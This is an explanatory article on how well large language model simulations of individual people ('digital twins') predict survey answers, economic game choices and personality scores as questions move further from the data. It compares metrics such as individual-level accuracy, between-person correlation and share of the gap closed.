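# How the accuracy of AI simulations of individual people falls from familiar questions to novel and counterfactual ones

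## Simulating a particular person, and how fidelity is scored

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in the role of a real person. Researchers give the model information about someone, such as her past survey answers or an interview transcript, and instruct it to reply to a new question as she would. A model set up this way is a simulator. Many studies call a simulator with rich data about one individual a "digital twin".

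*Aplaud* (2026), a paper on predicting individual survey responses, lists the polling and market research firms YouGov and Kantar among the companies that already sell simulated answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions more personal proposed uses, such as software agents that would negotiate, work or even date on someone's behalf. A more ambitious idea is to ask a simulator what a person would conclude about a moral question after long reflection.

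These uses have little point unless the simulator is right about things nobody has asked the person, because answers already on file can be looked up. We therefore need to measure how much accuracy falls as questions move further from the data. To do that, we have to specify in what respect a question is new and use a score that drops when the simulator's answers stop reflecting anything specific to the person. The second requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because the most common score can stay high even when the answers use no information about that person.

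### Building and testing a simulator

The conditioning data is the information the simulation is given about the person. The target is the new question, choice or situation, and the ground truth is the person's real response to it. Fidelity is how closely the simulated response matches the ground truth.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure clearly in *Twin-2K-500*, whose data several later studies use. They surveyed about 2,000 Americans in four waves over roughly five weeks, with questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, along with a pricing study and classic experiments on biases in judgement. They then split each person's record into three files. The persona file contains everything except the experiments and the pricing study, and it goes into the model's prompt as plain text listing each question, its options and the person's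 answer. The evaluation file holds the correct answers, which are the person's original responses to the experiments and the pricing study. The retest file contains the person's responses to the same items in the fourth wave, and they use it only to measure how consistent people are with themselves. The model answers the experiment and pricing questions, and a script compares its answers with the evaluation file.

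Studies differ mostly in what they put into the prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compare demographic facts, a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, survey answers, and two-hour interviews. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, use people's Facebook posts. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also vary the form, presenting records from a long-running German household panel either as a condensed description of the person or as the raw sequence of questions and answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) adds the option of searching a person's past answers and showing the model only those that resemble the target question.

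The other route is fine-tuning, which means training the model further so that its internal weights change. *Aplaud* frames the task as using a fine-tuned model to predict one individual's responses to unseen survey questions from that person's earlier answers. The choice of training data strongly affects what the scores show. Park and colleagues fine-tune one model on other participants' answers to the same questions they want to predict. That model has learned how people in general answer those questions, which is information nobody has for a truly new question. Its scores are therefore evidence about accuracy on new people more than on new questions.

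A fair test must also withhold answers to questions that closely resemble the target question. If the interviewer asked nearly the same thing, the model can find the answer in the transcript. Park and colleagues therefore dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with their interview script, and when they tested a personality item, they removed every other item on the same trait from the prompt. Without such screening, a study may describe its targets as unseen when the prompt effectively contains the answers.

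### Five ways a question can be new

Even a well-screened question may be barely new. An unseen item from a familiar survey is still close to the data if the person has already talked about its subject. Suppose a nurse gave a two-hour interview in 2024 about her upbringing, work and politics. A question to her simulator can differ from that interview in five ways, and whether anyone could ever check the answer depends heavily on which.

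| What is new | Example | Where ground truth could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What does she think of factory farming, which the interview never touched? | Ask her now |
| Time | How will she answer the same political questions in 2030? | Ask her again in 2030 |
| Stimulus or experiment | How much money will she share in a game she has never played? | Have her play it |
| Situation | What would she do if her hospital closed? What would she have done had she never trained as a nurse? | Wait and see, in the first case; nowhere, in the second |
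| State of the person | What would she think about assisted dying after a year of reading and argument? | Put her through the year |

These kinds of novelty can occur in any combination. For example, an advertisement that she first sees in 2030 for a product that does not exist yet is new in topic, time and stimulus.

A new experiment differs from a new situation in that the person actually goes through it, so researchers can score the simulation against her real response. For a hypothetical situation, they can ask her what she would do, but her prediction may be wrong. For a counterfactual past, there is no ground truth to score against.

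Changing one detail of a situation in a prompt can also change others that the researcher meant to leave alone. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, build on earlier work by Gui and Toubia and point out that telling a model someone is 65 may change the simulated person's retirement status, health or income as well as their age.

In the last row of the table, the person herself changes. The target is her reflective conclusion, which is the view she would hold after better information, more time and careful thought. Her present answers are only indirect evidence of that view.

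### Accuracy and correlation

The usual score for a single person's answers is individual-level accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between simulated and real answers) ÷ (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6. If someone answers 5 and her simulator answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A perfect match scores 1 and the largest possible miss scores 0. Some questions, such as religion, have options with no order, so the gap between two answers can't be measured, and Kinzinger and Hartmann give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

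Some studies count exact matches throughout, as Park and colleagues do for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. This score and the one from the formula above are both called accuracy, but they are not comparable. An answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833 under the formula and 0 under exact matching.

Between-person correlation shows, for one question at a time, how well the simulated answers reproduce who scores higher than whom. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the differences between people's simulated answers are exactly proportional to the differences between their real ones, whatever the overall level of the simulated answers. If a simulator gives everyone the same answer, the correlation can't be calculated, and researchers conventionally record it as 0.

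A small example shows how much these scores can differ. Five people answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4 to a question on a 1 to 7 scale.

| Guesses for the five people | Exact matches | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.933 | 0 by convention |
| 5, 6, 6, 7, 6 | 0 of 5 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Random whole numbers from 1 to 7 | 1 in 7, on average | 0.705, on average | 0, on average |

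Guessing 4 for everyone misses two of the five people by one point each, so the average gap is 0.4. Dividing that by the scale's range of 6 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an accuracy of 0.933, even though the guesses contain no information about any individual. The guesses 5, 6, 6, 7, 6 capture every difference between the five people but are all two points too high, so their accuracy is only 0.667, which is lower than random guesses from 1 to 7 would score on average.

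Any shuffle of the guesses 5, 6, 6, 7 and 6 among the five people leaves accuracy at 0.667, because no guess is lower than any real answer, so the total error is always ten points. Correlation drops from 1 to an average of 0. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses shuffling as a general test. A score that stays the same when the predictions are assigned to the wrong people doesn't measure how well they distinguish one person from another.

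Adding personal data to a simulator can produce the same split. Peng and colleagues describe two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulator given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is unchanged, but the predictions based on full records distinguish the two people.

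Some studies calculate correlation across questions for each person (a profile correlation, in Zhang and Ma's terms) instead of across people for each question (an item-level correlation). A high profile correlation is weak evidence that a simulator captures what is distinctive about any individual. Nearly everybody agrees more strongly that children need love than that taxes are too low, so a simulator that gives the same set of answers for everyone can still track how one person's answers vary from question to question.

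Two more checks help detect simulators that always guess near the middle. One is the spread of the simulated answers divided by the spread of the real ones, which is 0 if the simulator gives everyone a 4. The other, from Di Cursi and colleagues, is to report error separately for people in the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter of a trait. Such simulators do well on ordinary people and badly on unusual ones, a difference that an overall average doesn't show.

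### Baselines, and people's own consistency

An accuracy of 0.75 means little without knowing what score is possible with no information about the person. The simplest baseline is random guessing, which, as the example shows, can score about 0.7 on a seven-point scale when most people answer near the middle.

The next baseline is a simulator with no personal data. The model gets the same question with an empty description of the person, and its answer is called the model prior. Another baseline is the average human answer to the target question, which Ahn and colleagues call the item-mean baseline, or the most common answer. Both are hard to beat, but they require other people's answers to the same question, so only the model prior is available for a question that no human has answered.

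The demographics-only baseline is a simulator that is given only facts such as age, sex, education and party; Peng and colleagues use 14 of them. The person-specific signal is the accuracy that a simulator gains over this baseline when it is also given information about the individual. Fidelity decay is the loss of that signal as the target becomes less similar to the conditioning data.

Test-retest consistency is at the other end of the range. People asked the same questions twice do not repeat all their answers, because their attention wanders, their moods shift, and some never had a settled view. Park and colleagues repeat their questions after two weeks, when few real attitudes should have changed. Scoring a person's second answers as if they were predictions of the first gives a natural benchmark for a simulator. It is not a strict upper limit, because the second answers contain noise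 that a good predictor could avoid.

Many studies divide the simulator's accuracy by this benchmark and report the result as normalized accuracy. This ratio makes simulators look better than they are. Suppose the five people answer again two weeks later and give 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, so that one of them has moved by one point. Their test-retest consistency is 0.967. Guessing 4 for everyone has a normalized accuracy of 0.933/0.967, or 97 percent. This simulator could therefore be reported as 97 percent as accurate as the people themselves, even though it uses no information about any of them.

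### The share of the gap closed

Dividing by consistency corrects for noise at the top of the range and leaves the free points at the bottom. A better measure subtracts those as well:

share of the gap closed = (simulator − demographics-only) ÷ (test-retest − demographics-only)

A value of 0 means that the rich personal data added nothing to the demographics, and a value of 1 means that the simulator matches people's consistency with themselves. In a made-up example, demographics alone score 0.70, the simulator scores 0.74, and test-retest consistency is 0.80, so the simulator has closed 0.04 of a 0.10 gap, or 40 percent. If the simulator falls to 0.71 on a more distant topic and the other two figures stay the same, raw accuracy falls by three points and normalized accuracy falls from 93 to 89 percent, both of which look like small drops. But the share of the gap closed falls from 40 to 10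 percent, which means the simulator has lost three quarters of the person-specific signal.

Park and colleagues report some of their own results in this form. Economists developed nearly the same formula to measure how much of the predictable variation in behaviour a theory captures. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) introduced the idea, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) writes it as baseline error minus model error, divided by baseline error minus the best achievable error. Because accuracy is one minus error, the two formulas have the same structure, but their top benchmarks differ. Economists estimate the best achievable prediction with a lookup table, which requires many observations for each combination of inputs. Researchers can't build such a table for simulators because no two people give the same two-hour interview,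 so they use test-retest consistency instead.

The formula is unstable when people's consistency is barely above the demographics-only score, because the denominator is then tiny. If the demographics-only simulator in the five-person example guesses 4 for everyone, the guesses 5, 6, 6, 7, 6 close −800 percent of the gap in accuracy but 118 percent of the gap in correlation, where the retest reaches 0.85.

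An interview might only reduce some general error in the model's predictions, such as guessing too high for everybody. This would raise accuracy, and the share with it, even though the model had learned nothing about how people differ from one another. Shuffling the predictions between people would reveal this, and so would the correlation.

### How the personal signal can vanish unnoticed

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts, which explains most of this behaviour. A person's answer is the average human answer to that question plus the person's own deviation from it. The deviation consists of a stable signal, which would show up again on a retest, and noise. The stable signal also has two parts. The person signal is a general tendency, such as rating almost everything a point higher than others do. The rest is specific to the question, such as an otherwise ordinary person's strong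 dislike of fireworks.

A simulator that predicts the average answer for everyone makes an error equal to each person's deviation from that average. Where people mostly agree, deviations are small, so accuracy is high even without personal data. In the five-person example, a perfect simulator scores 1 and one with no personal data scores 0.933, so personal data can raise the score by at most 0.067. The same holds when scoring counts exact matches. If nine people in ten say yes to a question, predicting yes for everyone is right 90 percent of the time, even though it is wrong for everyone who says no.

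As questions move further from what the interview covered, the simulator has less relevant information, its estimates of personal deviations shrink towards zero, and its answers approach the model prior. Correlation then falls to zero, but accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.933 if the prior is a good guess at the human average.

Conversely, a model may misjudge how people in general feel about an unfamiliar subject and still rank individuals correctly, as with the guesses that were two points too high. Raw accuracy then falls steeply even though the person-specific signal is intact. A small survey could easily fix this kind of error by revealing the two-point difference, which could then be subtracted. No such survey is possible for a counterfactual past, or for the views people would reach after reflection that none of them has done.

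## Why accuracy should fall with distance, and how distance is measured

Known answers help predict a new one only if something influences both. A person's views on taxes help predict her views on welfare because her politics affects both, but they help much less in predicting her taste in music. A simple statistical model quantifies this and shows why more data of the same kind does little to improve predictions for a distant question.

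### One trait behind every answer

Suppose one trait, such as trust in institutions, influences every answer people give. The trait and the answers are each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each of *k* known answers has a correlation of *a* with the trait, and the target answer has a correlation of *b* with it. Psychologists call these correlations loadings. Everything else that affects an answer is unrelated to the trait and to the other answers.

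Since the known answers all load equally, the best predictor just adds them up. Each known answer has a covariance of ab with the target, so the sum has a covariance of kab. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)a², where the first k comes from the answers' own variances and the rest from the a² that every pair of answers shares. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the highest correlation that any simulator could reach:

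best achievable correlation = b × √( k a² / (1 + (k − 1) a²) )

The square root is the correlation between the summed answers and the trait, or how well the data identifies where the person stands. It approaches 1 as k grows, so the whole expression can never exceed b. With a = 0.5, the results are:

| Known answers (k) | Correlation with the trait | Best correlation with a near target (b = 0.6) | Best correlation with a distant target (b = 0.2) |
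|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

These loadings are illustrative and don't come from any survey. Twenty answers already identify the trait quite well, and another 480 raise the correlation for the distant target only from about 0.19 to 0.20. The weak link between the trait and the target limits the prediction, and more data about the trait can't strengthen that link.

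The best prediction for one person, in standard deviations from the question's average, is b times her estimated position on the trait. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example is 1.5 standard deviations above average in trust, as estimated from 20 answers, and the target is a seven-point question with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If b is 0.6, the best prediction is 4 + 0.6 × 1.5 × 1.2, or 5.08. If b is 0.2, it is 4.36, and if b is 0, it is 4, as it is for everyone. A simulator usually lacks the human average and has to use its own estimate, so as b falls its answer should shrink towards the model prior.

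Individual-level accuracy falls only slightly despite this loss, as in the five-person example. If answers follow a bell curve, predicting the average for everyone scores 0.840 on this question, while the best predictions from 20 answers score 0.868 when b is 0.6 and 0.843 when b is 0.2.

### What real people add

People's beliefs vary along more than one dimension. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements as true or false. A factor analysis, which groups answers that vary together, produced nine separate factors that together accounted for 72 percent of the variance.

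When answers depend on several traits, the kind of data matters more than the amount. Suppose the nurse's opinion of factory farming has a loading of 0.2 on her politics and 0.6 on an unrelated trait, her concern for animals. Suppose also that each of her known answers has a loading of 0.5 on the trait it measures. With 20 political answers, the best possible correlation between her predicted and actual opinions is 0.19, and with 500 it is 0.20. Adding five answers about animals to the original 20 raises it to 0.51.

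Chuang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving language models each respondent's demographics and then adding one of the respondent's opinions. With GPT-3.5, adding an opinion from the same factor as the target reduced the average error from 1.70 to 1.34 points on the six-point scale, while an opinion from a different factor left it at 1.67. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, with an error of 1.33 from demographics alone, 1.16 with a same-factor opinion and 1.35 with a different-factor one. A shared factor doesn't guarantee much transfer, however. GPT-3.5's error halved on ghosts and other supernatural beliefs but fell only from 1.41 to 1.34 on partisan questions. Since these figures are errors and not correlations, some of the gain may also come from correcting the general level of the answers.

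People also have opinions that no broad trait explains, and their answers contain noise. Suppose the target question has a loading of 0.2 on a broad trait, and people's answers to it correlate at 0.7 with their own answers two weeks later. The trait then accounts for 4 percent of the variance, stable opinions specific to that question for 66 percent, and noise for the other 30 percent. A simulator given only the trait can reach a correlation of at most 0.20, while the person's own earlier answer would reach 0.70. To do better, the simulator needs the person's answer to another question that reflects the same specific opinion, and the closest such questions are the near-duplicates that a fair test removes.

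Simulators seem to overestimate how closely people's opinions on different issues are linked. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) concludes that language models capture important parts of the hidden structure of human belief systems, which gives some reason to expect that they can predict opinions on new topics. But *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) finds that models given a short description of a person make the links between issues too strong. The simulated respondents follow the party line too closely, and members of the same party differ too little from one another.

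In the one-trait model, this amounts to using too large a value of b. If a simulator treats a question with a loading of 0.2 as though the loading were 0.6, its correlation stays at 0.19, but its average squared error is about 10 percent higher than if it gave everyone the average answer. The error is higher whenever the assumed loading is more than twice the true one. So fidelity on distant questions may not level off at the model prior, because an overconfident simulator can do worse with personal data than without it.

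Adding random variation to the answers is a poor remedy. When *Latent-Predisposition Personas* tried this on Alibaba's Qwen models, the simulated people were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as real people over ten days. The paper's own method instead gives each simulated person stable deviations from the party's position on particular issues. This makes the population more realistic, but the deviations don't come from any respondent's answers, so we can't use them to infer what a particular person thinks about a particular issue.

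### Distance in wording and topic

Researchers rarely know b for a new question, so they need some other way to judge how far it is from the data. The cheapest way is to compare the wording. An embedding model turns each question into a long list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for two such lists u and v is

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

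Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The distance from a target question to a person's data could then be one minus the target's similarity to the nearest question that person has answered. Simulators that retrieve a person's most relevant past answers depend on a measure like this. One version in the Dutch panel study *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* retrieves answers this way.

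The wording of survey questions helps predict how their answers vary together. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, trained a model to predict the correlation between two questions from their text alone. On new questions, its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between single questions and at 0.84 with those between whole scales, according to *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on software for this kind of analysis. These are impressive results for a method that needs no respondents, but for single questions the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in how strongly answers are related.

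In Chuang and colleagues' survey, statements that are close in wording and subject can belong to different factors. One statement is that intelligent beings from outer space have not visited the Earth in spaceships, and another is that aliens have not abducted human beings. Answers about alien visits go with answers about ghosts and astrology, while answers about abductions go with those about mind reading and witches. Conversely, the abduction factor also includes the statements that food dropped on the floor for under five seconds can become contaminated and that nobody can control someone else's actions with their mind, which no comparison of wording would put together. A few careless respondents may have given odd answers to all the statements in this factor, in which case it reflects carelessness rather than opinion.

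An even closer pair of questions comes from the General Social Survey, which asks why Black Americans have worse jobs, incomes and housing than white Americans on average. One question asks whether the reason is a lack of educational opportunity, and another asks whether it is less inborn ability to learn, in otherwise almost identical words. Figures in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) imply that people split almost evenly on the opportunity question, while only about 8 percent give the minority answer to the ability question. With splits that different, the correlation between the answers can't be stronger than about 0.29, however closely the two beliefs are related.

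Embeddings also have trouble distinguishing a statement from its opposite. "I enjoy parties" and "I do not enjoy parties" are nearly the same text, but people who agree with one disagree with the other. To get 0.84, Hommel and Arslan had to know in advance which questions ran in the opposite direction and reverse the sign of those questions' embeddings. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) proposes checking for such problems by testing whether two questions about the same concept in different words are closer than two questions about different concepts in the same words.

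In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) trained an embedding model on nearly 200,000 votes by about 40,000 users of a debating website. They tested whether the model placed a belief closer to one that the same people tend to hold than to one they tend to reject. An ordinary embedding model got this right 37.6 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, presumably because the opposite of a belief uses almost the same words. After training on the votes, the model got 67.4 percent right on pairs it had not seen.

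Lee and colleagues then represented each user as the average of her known beliefs and predicted that in a new debate she would vote for whichever side was closer. This was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always choosing the more common side. Accuracy fell as the two sides got further from the user's known beliefs, until it reached 50 percent, or chance. Votes on religion and philosophy were easier to predict than votes on sports and games.

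This directly measures how accuracy falls with distance, but some of the decline is built in because the predictor uses the same distances that Lee and colleagues plot accuracy against. The accuracy of a predictor that used other information might fall more slowly. The one chat model they tried, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, was right only 54 percent of the time overall, but it dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

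A cruder approach is to label questions by topic and withhold every question on one topic. This is stricter than withholding questions at random, which usually leaves others on the same topic in the prompt. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) splits questions within a single domain and finds that simulations of demographic groups improve as the share of questions used to build the personas rises from 20 to 80 percent. One explanation it offers is that more questions reveal attitudes on topics related to the withheld ones, in which case the gain is evidence only about near targets.

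Topic labels don't measure how far apart two questions are, and they can make the distance look larger or smaller than it is. In Chuang and colleagues' data, statements about gun laws and about the causes of global warming load on the same partisan factor. Because partisanship helps explain the answers to both, predicting one from the other is a smaller step than the change of topic suggests.

### Distance in how people answer

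If other people have answered both the known questions and the target, researchers can measure the connection directly. They fit a regression that predicts the target from the known answers and calculate R², the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. In the one-trait example with 20 known answers, R² is the square of the best correlation, so it is 0.31 for the near target and 0.03 for the distant one. An ordinary regression misses curved relationships and combinations of answers, which more flexible methods such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, can detect. With hundreds of known answers and only a few hundred people, the regression will also fit chance patterns, so researchers should calculate R² on people they did not use to fit it.

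Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used R² to study when personal information helps a language model. They first examined ten sets of people's ratings of texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Facts about the raters, mostly demographic, explained at most 11 percent of the variance in any set. A longer list of demographics, attitudes and behaviours explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

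Adding this information to the prompt made little difference to the ratings. On one set of toxicity ratings, where it explained about 3 percent of the variance, the R² of GPT-4's predictions fell from 0.56 to 0.53. Those predictions could be fairly good without any personal data because most of the predictable variation came from the texts, which the model could read.

To remove that influence, Hu and Collier used the American National Election Studies, a large survey in which everyone answers the same questions. They took 600 respondents and 21 questions and described each person at two levels of detail, which gave 42 combinations of question and description. For each combination, they compared the R² of a regression fitted to the human answers with the R² of a language model's predictions. With the more detailed description, the regression explained 66 percent of the variance in approval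 of the president's handling of the economy, but only 22 percent of the variance in answers to a question on immigration checks.

The models' performance rose roughly linearly with how well the personal information predicted people's answers in the regression. One of the best models, Tulu 2 with 70 billion parameters, captured 81 percent of the variance that the regression explained. When the regression's R² was below 0.1, the model's R² was often zero. The distant target in the one-trait example has an R² of 0.03, so on this evidence a simulator might well gain no accuracy from a link that is real but weak.

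This evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, and stronger ones may be able to use personal data that is more weakly related to the target. The personal data may also support better predictions than the regression produced, because the regression ignores interactions between variables. Still, the basic result matches the one-trait model's prediction that personal data helps to the extent that it is related to the target.

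Fröhling and colleagues ran a newer test on four surveys from the United States and Germany, with six models and 20 target questions per survey. For each target, they described every respondent by five of her other answers and varied how they chose the five. Choosing the answers with the highest correlation to the target worked best, ahead of choosing the questions with the most similar embeddings and asking the language model which answers would be most useful. The models' choices also varied between runs. Even for the most consistent model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the question it chose most often for a given target was among the five in only 58 percent of runs on average.

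Their scores compare the overall distributions of simulated and real answers, so the result doesn't show that the simulations predicted individuals' answers correctly. It does suggest that correlation identifies relevant data better than wording does. But calculating a correlation with the target question requires people's answers to that question. When nobody has answered it, researchers have to use wording or the model's own judgement, which both did worse here.

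The measure that best matches the person-specific signal is conditional mutual information. It is the reduction in uncertainty about the target answer Y from learning a person's data X when her demographics D are already known:

I(Y; X | D) = H(Y | D) − H(Y | X, D)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If demographics provide no information and answers follow a bell curve, the 20 known answers in the one-trait example provide 0.27 bits about the near target and less than 0.03 bits about the distant one. Mutual information also detects relationships that correlation misses. If people on the far left and far right both distrust a news channel while moderates trust it, the correlation between ideology and trust may be zero, even though someone's ideology is very informative about whether they trust the channel.

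In practice, it is hard to estimate how much relevant information an interview contains. Researchers can't build a lookup table for interviews, so they have to train a model to make the predictions and see how much the interview improves them. A low estimate could mean that the interview contains little relevant information, or that the model is bad at using it.

### A bound from learning theory

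Machine learning researchers have a general result about moving from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a predictor that gives yes-or-no answers, has learned from one set of cases, the source, and now faces another, the target. Leaving out a correction for small samples, they prove that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

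For a simulator, source error is the share of familiar questions it gets wrong. Divergence measures how different the new cases look from the familiar ones, without using their answers. To estimate it, researchers train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, add up its error rates on the two groups, subtract the total from 1 and double the result. The divergence is 0 if the classifier can only guess, because it is then wrong half the time on each group, and 2 if it is never wrong. The bound uses a variant of this measure, in which the classifier identifies cases where two possible predictors would disagree.

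The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single predictor can achieve on the source and target. If λ is large, no single predictor works well on both, and learning from the source alone can't be relied on to produce a good predictor for the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that λ can be large even when the divergence is zero. Two sets of questions can look alike and still have answers that follow different rules, as the two General Social Survey questions nearly do.

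The bound sets a maximum for the error but doesn't predict it, and the maximum is often too high to be useful. Suppose a simulator gets 20 percent of familiar questions wrong and the divergence is 1.6, which corresponds to a classifier that is wrong 10 percent of the time on each group. The first two terms already add up to 1, so the bound allows any error rate. A smaller divergence would give a tighter limit, but only if λ is small too, and estimating λ requires real answers to the target questions. Researchers can only assume a value for λ when the questions are about a counterfactual past or a reflective conclusion that nobody has reached.

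## Held-out answers from surveys the person has already taken

The questions closest to a person's known data come from a survey she has already taken. The simulator gets her other answers and predicts the one held out. That answer has the same format and date as the answers in the prompt, and often the same topic. Accuracy on these questions is the baseline for measuring how much accuracy falls on less familiar ones.

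### Attitudes in the General Social Survey

Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, following a script about their lives and opinions and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games. They later repeated everything except the interview.

One simulator was given only the interview. Another was given the person's answers to the personality questionnaire and to all the survey questions except the few it was being asked. A third was given both. In the first analysis, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, normalized accuracy was 83 percent with the interview, 82 percent with the answers, 86 percent with both and 71 percent with demographics alone. A 2026 revision using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised these figures to 88, 88, 92 and 77 percent. The table shows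 raw accuracy, measured as exact matches on 150 questions, and the share of the gap closed.

| What the simulator sees | GPT-4o accuracy | Share of gap closed | Opus 5.5 accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 56.2% | 0% | 60.4% | 0% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 40% | 69.4% | 47% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 37% | 69.3% | 46% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 52% | 72.8% | 65% |
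| Retest, for comparison | 79.5% | 100% | 79.5% | 100% |

Opus 5.5, the newer model, scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the full data and 4.2 points higher with demographics alone, so most of its improvement came from better guesses about people in general. The interview and survey answers added 12.4 points with Opus 5.5, barely more than the 12.1 they added with GPT-4o. The share of the gap that was closed rose mainly because the gap itself shrank.

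Demographics are a weak baseline. Giving everyone the most common answer in the sample scores 59.3 percent, one point less than Opus 5.5 with demographics. In a subsample of 200 people, the demographics-only simulator agreed with a simulator that had no personal data 75 percent of the time and with the person 61 percent of the time. The simulator with the full data agreed with the no-data simulator 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time, so it was using the individual's data.

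For questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues estimate the correlation between the underlying opinions by treating the answer options as coarse steps on a continuous scale. The correlation is 0.64 between the full-data simulator's answers and the participants' answers, and 0.76 between the participants' own first and second answers.

These scores compare the simulator's predictions with answers from the same round of data collection as its survey data. The retest measures people's consistency across two weeks, so it is fairer to score the simulator against their second answers. On that measure, the full-data simulator falls from 72.8 to 70.7 percent while the demographics-only one stays at about 60.3, which reduces the share of the gap closed from 65 to 54 percent. The interview-only simulator loses only 0.9 points. Some of what the simulator learns from a person's survey answers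 may be specific to that occasion, such as their mood or how they happened to read the questions.

### How much of the answer is already in the data

Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. If they had kept them, the interview simulator would have scored 72.4 percent instead of 69.4.

Even after this screening, many answers were in the transcripts. For 200 participants, Opus 5.5 read the whole interview and judged whether it stated or implied the person's answer to each remaining question. The interviews stated 10.5 percent of the answers and implied another 31 percent. For example, someone who says she has been on disability for 17 years has implied that she has no supervisor at work. The transcripts stated or implied about 70 percent of answers about facts and behaviours, but only about a quarter of answers about political, social and moral attitudes.

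The interview simulator beats the demographics-only one by 9 points overall, but by only 5 points on questions whose answers the transcript neither states nor implies. So almost half of the advantage disappears on these questions, even within a single survey, although some of the difference may arise because they are a different kind of question. The 5-point advantage is more relevant to predicting answers to new questions, since few people will happen to have answered those in their interviews.

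Most of the interview is redundant for this purpose. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, keeping about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. This is roughly what the one-trait model predicts.

Two other models were trained on other participants' answers to the target questions. A set of decision trees that used demographics and survey answers reached 72.6 percent, about the same as Opus 5.5 with the full data and no such training. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model, fine-tuned on both interviews and survey answers, reached 75.2 percent. This suggests that the data contains somewhat more information than Opus 5.5 extracts from it, but none of these methods matched the retest.

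### Personality and economic games

The personality questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The economic games involved real money. In the dictator game, for example, participants decided how much of $5 to give to a stranger, and in the public goods game they chose how much of $4 to put into a pool that was doubled and split equally among four people.

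| Outcome | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, exact matches | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 65% |
| Big Five, average error on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Games, average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.274 | 0.287 | 0.21 | about −20% |
| Games, between-person correlation | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 18% |

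On the Big Five, personal data closes about half the gap. The normalized score makes the simulator look much better. It was 0.80 for the GPT-4o interview simulator and is now 0.95, or 1.00 with survey answers added. Even at 1.00, the simulator falls short of the retest, with a raw correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.95. The normalized score is presumably higher than the ratio of these correlations because it averages ratios calculated separately for each person.

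These are also profile correlations, each based on just five trait scores. Across people, the interview simulator's trait scores correlate at only 0.56 with the real ones, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

Personal data did not reduce the average error in the games. The small increase in error in the table is not statistically significant, and guessing the sample average for everyone does about as well, with an error of 0.28. The interview simulator's normalized score was 0.66 with GPT-4o and is 0.48 with Opus 5.5, lower than the 0.61 for demographics alone. This score mostly depends on predicting which games people tend to be generous in. Within each game, personal data helps a little to identify who gives more, but the correlation is 0.11, a quarter of the retest correlation.

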